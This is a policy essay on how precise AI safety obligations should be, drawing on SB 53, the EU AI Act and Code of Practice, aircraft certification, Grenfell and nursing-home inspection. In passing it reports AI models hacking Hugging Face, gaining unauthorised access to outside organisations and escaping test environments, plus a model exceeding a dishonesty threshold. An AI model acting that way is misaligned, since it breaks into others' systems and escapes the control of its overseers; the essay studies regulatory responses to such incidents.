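A careless company that makes 20 vague promises may break none of them, even if it does much less testing than a careful competitor. Counting broken promises would then make the careless company look better and give the careful one a reason to make its own promises vaguer.

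Precision is still valuable to outsiders because it lets them detect a breach. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a named test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could see that the score needed explaining. Nobody could have made that comparison if the framework had promised only "acceptable honesty".

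The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, may be less tolerant of vagueness than the courts are in shareholder suits. It can act against deceptive practices without proving that the company meant to deceive. Under its policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and it matters to their choices. The agency generally ignores obvious puffery, but it considers the overall impression a claim makes. Consumers who read that a model went through "rigorous safety testing" would expect at least some serious tests, so the FTC could act against a company that had done almost none, even though "rigorous" is vague.

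In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas seek evidence and don't show that either company deceived anyone. If the investigation leads to a case, the result could show how specific a safety claim has to be before a company can be held responsible for it.

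### Whether companies should write the detail

The main argument for SB 53's method is that companies know the most about their models. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. AEI, another think tank, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

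Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report, has also argued that the act's lack of prescription is a strength. In Gallagher's summary, nobody in government can yet define the best precautions, so technologists should lead. Ball now works for OpenAI, one of the Carnegie report's writers has moved to Anthropic, and another has joined the Californian office that receives the companies' incident reports. Readers should know about these connections, although according to the report the contributions came before the moves, and people with this expertise have few other places to work.

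The argument for trusting companies depends on verification, but SB 53 gives officials few ways to check what a company tells them. They receive summaries and incident reports, but the act doesn't provide for inspections or let them order tests. A developer's public report must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the developer can comply by reporting that none were. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they treat the level of detail in company frameworks as something the state must still decide as it implements the law.

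Gallagher argues for minimum content because an audit of a hollow framework proves little. If a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the company will pass once an auditor confirms that it considered its safeguards appropriate. Gallagher concedes that politicians probably shouldn't write the technical details, but argues that companies shouldn't either, and suggests financial accounting as a model. In the United States, an independent body of experts writes the accounting rules under the oversight of a federal regulator, and companies have to follow them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments set the goals and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods.

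California could get part of the benefit without creating such a body. The law could require every framework to contain, for each catastrophic risk:

- a named test
- a result that counts as failing
- an act that must follow a failure
- a deadline for that act

The company would still choose what to write in each place. It could choose a very easy limit, but outsiders could compare it with other companies' limits and ask why it was so much easier. This requirement would take one sentence in the statute and would stop companies from gaining a legal advantage by leaving the numbers out. It would work less well for risks that nobody can yet test reliably, because a company might invent a meaningless number. For those risks, the law could accept an explanation of why no reliable test exists, provided an outside expert had reviewed it.

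### The first year, and proposals to go further

Little is publicly known about how California has enforced SB 53. The best-known complaint is the Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The lack of public information doesn't show that the state is doing nothing. Companies regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised overviews of incidents from 1 January 2027.

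Employees may be the state's best source of evidence in the meantime. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee can tell the state that a safety test never took place, which the state would not learn from any published document. But the employee can show that the company broke its framework only if the framework required the test.

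California has since taken a step towards outside audits. de Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, reports that new laws will create a commission on AI standards and a registry of certified auditors, with registration mandatory from 1 January 2029, but don't yet require an audit of any model. Setting up the auditing system first makes some sense, because New York's experience with hiring software showed the problems that can arise when a law requires audits before anyone has agreed on how to do them. California will still need a separate law to make developers hire the auditors, as the early draft of SB 53 would have done.

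OpenAI asked California for a stronger law in August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes two requests. Developers would have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both changes would write required actions into the law instead of leaving them to each company's framework.

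OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed suspected that the new rules would also hold back competitors. OpenAI had already begun this kind of monitoring and described its new security measures as causing "great cost and delays". It could easily meet much of the proposed law, while smaller rivals would have to spend money they might not have. This is a reason to set the requirements carefully, perhaps with an exemption for small developers like the one in SB 53, but not to reject them. A norm that OpenAI already meets would still stop it from ending the monitoring later if it wanted to save money.

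Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction. In December 2025, it wanted federal law to set "flexible, lightweight requirements" for transparency. By June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it was proposing to require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results, and to let governments stop a release. Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a federal law that at least matched the strongest measures in this proposal. In March, the White House had recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

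## Leaving the detail to technical standards: aircraft, buildings and the EU AI Act

California lets each AI developer write the detail of its own legal duty. For aircraft and buildings, by contrast, the law has long set a short duty that anyone can read, and a subordinate document gives the figures, tests and methods that engineers use to meet it.

Technical standards are usually voluntary. A company may prove in some other way that it obeys the law, but most follow the standard because that is normally the easiest route to approval. Officials or engineers can also update a standard without a parliamentary vote. A law can therefore be very brief without losing detail, provided that the standard exists, covers the case at hand and is at least as strict as the legal duty.

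### One failure in a billion flight hours

American and European rules for large aircraft require any "catastrophic" failure to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance for manufacturers, explains both terms. A catastrophic failure kills several people and usually destroys the airplane. A failure is extremely improbable if it is not expected to happen during the working life of all airplanes of that type, which means a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. European guidance uses the same figure, as the training company Sassofia (2024) explains.

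Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* shows where the number came from:

1. In the 1970s, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide.
2. About 10 percent of them could be blamed on aircraft systems, which makes four per 10 million hours.
3. The goal was to improve on this, so the target became less than one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 possible failures that could each cause such an accident. Sharing the target equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

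The 10 percent and the 100 failures are rough guesses, so the one-in-a-billion limit is partly a convention. It still constrains manufacturers, because a design can fail to meet it. This suggests that AI regulators could set a limit before the science is exact.

The guidance sets looser limits for less serious failures.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
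|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few deaths | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

To apply the table, engineers list the ways in which a system can fail, rate each failure by its effect, look up the limit and calculate whether the design meets it. Suppose an airplane crashes only if a part fails while its backup is already broken without anyone having noticed. If the chance that the backup is broken is 1 in 1,000, and the main part fails once in a million hours, the probability per hour is

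1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The design just passes. If mechanics checked the backup less often and the chance that it was broken rose to 1 in 100, the design would fail by a factor of ten.

The FAA treats a manufacturer's calculations as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA's guidance isn't legally binding, and manufacturers can propose other methods, but the FAA decides whether to certify the airplane, so a manufacturer can't approve its own method.

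### How the 737 MAX avoided the strictest limit

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months, killing 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when either of two sensors indicated that the airplane was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. On both flights one sensor gave a false reading, and on the Indonesian flight the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

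According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing rated the unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counteract it with the controls, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer (the part of the tail that the software was moving).

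The rating determined which limit applied. The limit for a major failure is about one in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. If 1,500 airplanes fly 60,000 hours each, or 90 million hours altogether, the expected number of failures is about 900 at the major limit and 0.09 at the catastrophic limit. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the failure. Boeing did not have to show that MCAS met either of these catastrophic requirements, because the assumption about pilots had put it in a lower category.

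Boeing had tested its assumption in a flight simulator, but the test moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the real flights therefore faced several problems at once, instead of the single clear one in the simulator, and had to work out which procedure to follow.

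The NTSB found that the three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The assumption had some basis, because on the flight before the Indonesian crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same airplane, switched off the electric controls for the stabilizer and landed safely.

The lower layer was thus exact about how often a failure could happen but much vaguer about how to rate its severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the version in use when Boeing designed the MAX, let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond suitably, and it gave no clear instructions on testing the effect of several warnings at once. The 2024 version is more demanding. Where safety depends on the crew, the manufacturer should verify that the airplane gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in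 time. If they can't, the manufacturer has to change the system or the task.

The FAA still doesn't ask for the probability that pilots will make a mistake, because it doesn't consider such estimates feasible. This is sensible, since nobody can measure that probability well. Manufacturers have to use judgement, but they also have to check it with pilots and other specialists, and sometimes in a simulator.

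AI safety frameworks can have a similar problem. A company can set extremely strict safeguards for the highest level and never have to apply them if it never rates a model that high.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code that came into force on 1 January 1993. The code specifies the result a building must achieve and leaves the method to the builder. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the code was meant to make the building sector more innovative and efficient. The code's moisture clause requires roofs and outer walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage.

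Thousands of houses then leaked and rotted, in a crisis that Mosley (2025) dates to roughly 1995 to 2004. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion. Many of the houses had smooth cladding fixed directly to untreated timber frames, so water that got behind the cladding could not easily escape. In *North Shore City Council v The Attorney General*, the judges of the Supreme Court of New Zealand described failures "so widespread as to raise questions about systemic error in the regulatory system".

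The duty itself was strict. An article in the trade magazine Building Today argues that "not one leaky building complied" with the code, which is almost true by definition. On the constraint test, the moisture clause ruled out all of these houses.

Nobody could apply the clause at the right time, because councils had to approve houses from drawings, years before anyone could see whether the walls would rot. A set of official "acceptable solutions" beneath the code, which builders could copy, was supposed to give councils a test that worked on drawings. But according to Building Today, the original solution for outer walls barely covered three types of cladding and did not effectively cover windows. For anything else, designers had to rely on their own skill, and councils had to judge whether the result would meet the code. In the late 1990s, official guidance also began to accept untreated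 timber frames, which rot sooner when they get wet.

Feedback was also poor. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points out that local authorities ran the system separately and had weak channels for sharing what they learned, so a council that saw one type of wall fail had no reliable way to warn the others.

The political scientist Peter May examined the crisis in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003). His main concern was that the new system gave builders much more freedom but did too little to hold anyone accountable for the results. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), he found similar shortfalls in the regulation of fire safety, food and nuclear power plants. He warned that these shortfalls can lead to subtle forms of capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee.

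New Zealand's experience doesn't show that performance-based rules can't work. Zuccollo and Hensen question the usual verdict that the form of the law was to blame, and *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* notes that the country's 2004 replacement system was still performance-based, but more conservative.

Much of the repair took place in the lower layer, while the short duty to keep water out stayed the same. The revised solution for outer walls gives a house points for six risks, including wind, the number of storeys, narrow eaves and a complicated shape. A house with more points needs a drained gap behind many kinds of cladding, and one with more than 20 points falls outside the standard solution and needs its own design. A council official can work out the score from the drawings.

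### Grenfell Tower: guidance that was looser than the law

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. It spread from a kitchen to the outside of the building, where a recent refurbishment had added panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

English law already had a suitable duty. The Building Regulations required outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first report, in 2019, concluded that the tower's walls had failed this requirement because they had actively helped the fire to spread. "Adequately" is vague, but nobody could argue in good faith that those walls were adequate.

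Most of the industry worked from the official guidance, Approved Document B. For tall buildings, it accepted outer surfaces rated Class 0, a rating based on small laboratory tests of how a product's surface behaves in a fire. An aluminium panel with a highly flammable core could do well in such a test because its surface is metal. A builder could therefore follow the guidance on surfaces and still put up a wall that broke the law.

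The guidance also required insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings to be of limited combustibility. After the fire, the government claimed that "filler" had always included the core of a panel, but many in the industry had not read it that way. A more precise term might have kept the panels off tall buildings, or at least made the breach obvious.

The Inquiry's final report (2024) found that the government had missed many chances to correct this. In a large test for the government in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but the responsible department kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance. The Inquiry concluded that by 2016 the department was well aware of the danger and had failed to act.

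The report was equally critical of companies. It blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the makers and sellers of the cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed how dangerous they were when folded into the box-like shape used on the tower. The architects and contractors had also failed to check properly whether the materials were safe. Better guidance would not have made the companies honest, but it would have made the danger harder to hide, because a surface rating had allowed them to present a flammable panel as acceptable.

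England has since made the rule much more exact. Since December 2018, nearly all materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings with a floor at least 18 metres above the ground have needed one of the two best European fire ratings, A1 or A2-s1,d0. The second allows very little combustible content, little smoke and no burning droplets. Since 2022, the regulations have also banned thin metal panels on buildings of any height if a substantial layer inside them can release more than 35 megajoules of heat per kilogram. This rules out polyethylene, which releases roughly 45. The government removed Class 0 from the guidance in March 2025.

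These limits are in the regulations themselves, so builders can no longer avoid them by following looser guidance. As is usual with exact limits, some similar cases fall just outside them. A block of flats with its top floor at 17.9 metres falls outside the first ban, although a fire there is hardly less dangerous. The old duty to "adequately resist" fire still applies to that building, so England now has exact limits for the most dangerous cases and a broad standard for the rest.

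The Inquiry also recommended that each section of the guidance carry a clear warning that following it will not necessarily satisfy the law. The warning is accurate, but if officials can't be sure that their own guidance is sufficient, a small building firm will hardly know what else to do.

### The EU's high-risk systems and the missing standards

The EU AI Act uses the layered design for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that selects job candidates, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Other articles require risk management, good training data and human oversight in similarly general terms.

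Harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from European standards bodies, are supposed to provide the technical detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. For most high-risk systems the company also carries out the assessment itself, so the standard fills much of the role that an aviation regulator would. For some biometric systems, a company that applies the standards in full can skip the outside assessor it would otherwise need.

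In 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. Also in October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public comment.

The EU has now postponed the duties as well. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), rules for certain high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. In December 2026, a company selling hiring software therefore has no duty yet under the Act to make it appropriately accurate.

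The EU could have started enforcing the duties as broad standards and let courts decide what "appropriate" means. That would have protected people sooner, but thousands of companies, many of them too small to afford much legal advice, would have had to guess what the word required. The delay is defensible if the standards turn out to contain real limits.

They might not. The same standards have to cover systems as different as exam software and credit scoring, so they can hardly set one figure for accuracy. Consider two invented clauses:

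> The provider shall define an acceptable error rate and document its reasons.

> The provider shall measure the error rate for each group of users on data it did not use in training. It shall not sell the system if the rate for any group is more than twice the rate for another, unless an independent assessor has approved the reasons.

Both clauses would fit in a technical standard, and both use "shall", but a company could satisfy the first by writing down whatever error rate its product already had. Only the second could keep a product off the market. If the final standards consist mostly of clauses like the first, companies will gain a legal presumption of compliance by documenting their own choices.

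Much depends on who writes these clauses. National standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes. EU law requires these bodies to encourage small companies, consumers and workers to take part. The EU also funds some organisations to represent these groups, but those organisations can't vote on the final text. Drafting takes years of meetings, and standards bodies mostly don't pay the people who attend, so a large technology company can assign an employee much more easily than a charity can.

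The public may also have trouble reading the finished standards, because standards bodies hold the copyright and usually sell them. In a case about toy safety in March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. People can now cite this ruling when they ask the Commission for a standard, but having to ask is still a barrier, especially for a rejected job applicant who doesn't know which standard to ask for.

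### How exact the Code of Practice is

The detail for general-purpose models is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from more than 1,000 participants. It was published in July 2025 and is free to read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

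In Measure 4.2, the Code's main rule on whether to continue with a model, signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". This promise has a firm verb and no "where appropriate", so it is stronger than many in company frameworks. But under Measure 4.1, each company sets its own criteria for what counts as acceptable.

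The Code does limit this freedom. A company that uses risk tiers must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and allow a safety margin. It must also justify its criteria and send its framework to the Commission's AI Office. Under the invented release norm, a company could still choose a limit of 60 correct answers instead of 20, and every model would pass. The AI Office could object, but the Code contains no figure that it could cite.

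Other parts of the Code are much more exact. Except in exceptional circumstances, signatories must send a first report on a serious incident within these periods after learning of the model's involvement:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

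An official can check whether a company met a deadline without knowing much about AI. As in the frameworks California requires, drafters found it easier to agree on when a company must report than on which risks it may take.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days earlier (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

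On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler adds that the office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models.

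The main subject soon became the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews article.

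The Commission sent more questions in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was "currently assessing" the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An office with a few dozen evaluators needs a well-documented case before it confronts two of the world's richest AI companies, even if four months of letters may look slow.

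The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and legal experts also doubt how far the EU's powers reach (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Act gives the companies some support because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face incident involved one released model and one unreleased model, so the exemption might cover only the unreleased model's part in it. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's reach.

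According to an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, another weakness is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, such as how much computing they used and how their models scored. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. The 737 MAX case supports their argument, since a strict limit did not help when the regulator accepted the manufacturer's rating.

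### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already be certified to a technical standard on AI, ISO/IEC 42001. It was published in December 2023 and describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

To get a certificate, a company has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems it finds. An outside auditor checks this and returns for regular reviews. The certificate is therefore evidence of some organisational discipline, since a company that had never assessed the risks of its AI, or had nobody in charge of them, should not be able to get one.

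Certification to the standard doesn't show that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities or errors, so the company decides how much risk to accept. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. The company also chooses which products and departments the certificate covers, so readers need to see the certificate's scope as well as the certification logo.

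In the invented example, the developer could be certified and still release model A, which answered 45 of the 100 questions about pathogens. The developer would need a documented procedure for deciding what to do about such results, a record showing it had followed the procedure, and a manager with authority to accept the risk. The auditor would have no grounds to object to the score of 45.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act either. CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate quality management standard for that purpose, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation as well as to the public.

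### When a lower layer adds constraint

A lower-level document adds constraint if a product can fail to meet it and someone other than the manufacturer checks the judgements that decide which limit applies. The table compares the cases on these two points.

| Lower layer | What can fail it? | Who makes or checks the important judgements? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failure figures | A design that is too likely to fail | The manufacturer rates the severity, and the FAA reviews the rating |
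| New Zealand's first solution for outer walls | Only walls of the few types it covered | Councils, without a usable test for other types |
| Class 0 in England | Panels with a flammable surface, but not all those with a flammable core | Builders and local inspectors, relying on manufacturers' test reports |
| The EU Code's rule on proceeding | A model that exceeds the company's own criteria | The company, with possible review by the AI Office |
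| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company without the required procedures | An outside auditor, who checks procedures and not models |

Class 0 shows that these two conditions are not enough. Products could fail it and laboratories tested them against it, but the test measured the wrong thing. Such a limit can be worse than none, because builders who might have thought about what "adequately" requires could look up a rating instead.

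The legal effect of meeting a standard therefore matters too. Under the FAA's approach, following the guidance is evidence of compliance, but the agency can demand more if it learns of a gap in the guidance. The EU's harmonised standards give companies more assurance, because a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Companies reasonably want this certainty before they spend money on a product, but it makes a weak standard more harmful to the public, who may have to wait for officials to challenge or replace it.

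A drafter can reduce this cost by requiring someone to revise the lower document when evidence against it appears. For example, the Act could require the Commission to review a standard within 90 days if a system that passed it causes serious harm or fails a more realistic test. Officials in England had a failed test of this kind in 2001, but no rule required them to publish the result or change the guidance.

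## Leaving the judgement to inspectors: nursing homes in Australia and the United States

Nursing-home inspectors have an easier job than New Zealand's councils, which had to apply a short duty to houses that had not been built, because inspectors can walk around the building and talk to residents. Australia made use of this in 1987, when it adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes and left most of the detail to inspectors, while the United States relied on hundreds of specific rules. Studies of how consistently inspectors applied the two sets of norms are the strongest evidence that broad wording can bind.

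### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

After a series of scandals, the Australian government negotiated its standards with the industry, unions, professional bodies and consumer groups. One standard called for a "homelike environment" and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements", fine sentiments that nobody could enforce. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) recall that they agreed with the critics at first and were embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators.

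American rules had multiplied because almost everyone involved disliked broad ones. Homes complained that inspectors treated similar cases differently, consumer groups and lawyers thought vague rules were unenforceable, and legislators suspected inspectors of using their discretion to do nothing. Officials therefore split one broad rule into two narrower ones, then split each of those into three. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal rules. A reform cut the number to 357, but a law Congress passed in 1987 added many more. Most inspectors had over a thousand rules to check, including state rules.

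### Two opinions on the same home

To test whether Australian inspectors agreed with one another, the researchers sent an independent rater with the government team to 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. The raters were experienced nurses who worked alone, while the government teams had two or three inspectors. The rater and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", without knowing the other's ratings.

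The rater and the team gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 percent of the homes, although nobody had expected consistent verdicts on it. Agreement rose to 94 percent after they compared notes. For the total score across all 31 standards, the reliability of the blind ratings was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

High agreement means little if nearly every home passes, because two raters who each passed a random 90 percent of homes would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). But the average home in the study met only 18 of the 31 standards, or 58 percent. Random ratings with that pass rate would agree about half the time (0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 0.51). Braithwaite and Braithwaite also found that the two sides agreed about as often on failures as on passes.

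The standards clearly ruled something out, since even in the wider population the average home failed eight of them. Managers also mostly interpreted the standards as inspectors did. The researchers asked 410 directors of nursing, who run Australian homes, to rate their own homes soon after an inspection, and their ratings matched the inspectors' 92 percent of the time. Diver proposed a similar test of shared understanding, but with hypothetical cases instead of real ones.

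In each home, the rater and the team came from the same state, and the researchers' fieldwork suggested serious differences between states. Different groups of inspectors can therefore interpret a broad standard differently, even if each group applies it consistently. If Californian and European officials both had to judge whether an AI company's safeguards were "appropriate", each group might be consistent and still disagree with the other.

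The Australian department responsible for nursing homes helped fund the research, which is a reason for some caution, but the researchers had expected the standards to do badly.

### How much worse the American results were

Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare their results with three American studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

| Study | Homes | Time between visits | What the figure measures | Result |
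|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | None | Same rating for "homelike environment" | 88% |
| Wisconsin, state and federal teams | 20 | About 30 days | Violations cited by either team that both cited | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | Rules cited by the first team that the second also cited | 25% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Violations cited by either team that both cited | 58% |

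The percentages are not directly comparable, because the Australian figure includes homes that both sides passed, whereas the American figures leave out the hundreds of rules on which neither team found a problem. Suppose two American teams each cite 20 of 500 rules, with five in common, and two Australian raters each fail a home on 13 of 31 standards, with 11 in common. If the items both sides passed are left out, the American teams agree on 14% of rules and the Australian raters on 73% of standards. If those items are included, the figures are 94% and 87%.

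| Measure | American pair | Australian pair |
|---|---|---|
| The first's failures that the second also found | 5 / 20 = 25% | 11 / 13 = 85% |
| Failures found by either that both found | 5 / 35 = 14% | 11 / 15 = 73% |
| All items on which they agree | 470 / 500 = 94% | 27 / 31 = 87% |

The Australian pair does much better on the first two measures, but the American pair does better on the third, which is closest to the one used to get the 88 percent figure.

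In Wisconsin, the federal team arrived about a month after the state team, so the homes had time to change, but this probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Homes tend to fix problems after an inspection, yet the federal team found more of them. An internal government memo concluded that most of the problems the federal inspectors found had already existed when the state team visited.

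Even so, the best American result came from the study in which both teams visited at the same time. The independent teams found 84 percent of the violations that the state teams found, about the same as the figure for the invented Australian pair, but they also found many that the state teams missed. All the studies were small, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their conclusion about the two countries "may simply not be true". Their research is good evidence that inspectors can apply broad standards consistently, but weaker evidence that they apply them more consistently than they apply detailed rules.

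### Why a longer list can give inspectors more freedom

The researchers also watched 59 Australian and 44 American inspections to see how inspectors reached their verdicts. Australian teams could discuss every standard. They listed the good and bad points under each one, went back for more evidence if they needed it, and explained their ratings to the home's managers. If a home appealed against enforcement, a review panel saw the inspectors' worksheets.

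American teams could not do this for a thousand rules. They looked for general problems, searched the list for rules to cite, and marked the rest as met, usually without considering them. One team thought the problems with the food looked so serious that a dietician should investigate, so it marked every dietary rule as met. Two weeks later, the dietician found a great number of violations.

The long list of rules also let inspectors decide how severely a home was penalized for a violation. They could cite a problem under a rule that the home had broken before, which made it a repeat violation, or under a different rule with no real consequences. Legislators had written more rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that the extra rules widened it. An AI regulator with a thousand rules might likewise find a violation at almost any company it wanted to punish,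 and a reason to mark a company compliant if it didn't want to punish it.

Larger teams don't seem to solve the problem. The official teams in Tennessee averaged nearly nine members, including nurses, pharmacists and a fire inspector, but the second team repeated only a quarter of their citations. Computers could help with some rules, since software can run thousands of fixed tests on an AI model without missing any. The case for a short list is therefore strongest for questions that require human judgement.

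The Australian standards were also less open-ended than they sound. Inspectors had 20 pages of guidance on what to look for, and the process specified whose opinion counted. On food, for example, they judged whether the residents generally liked it, which two inspectors with different tastes can agree about. Ninety-three percent of directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. The text left out exact thresholds, but the inspections supplied evidence, an outside judge and a shared understanding of the words. All three are missing when a company promises "appropriate safeguards" and decides for itself whether its safeguards are appropriate.

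Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. To check whether residents controlled their own finances, Australian inspectors asked staff how the system worked and asked residents and visitors about problems. A full audit might have uncovered fraud that every inspector would have missed. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found errors in 10 percent of cases or more. Australian inspectors did not make this check, so they consistently missed such errors.

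### From inspection to accreditation

The Australian programme soon became less rigorous. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports that the programme's founders had planned to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved. By 1994, officials were treating them as minimum standards and taking pride in the rising pass rate. Consumer groups had by then moved on to other issues, while two industry associations were competing to look tough on inspectors. Raskolnikov's argument about vague law predicts this kind of drift when a regulator doesn't resist it.

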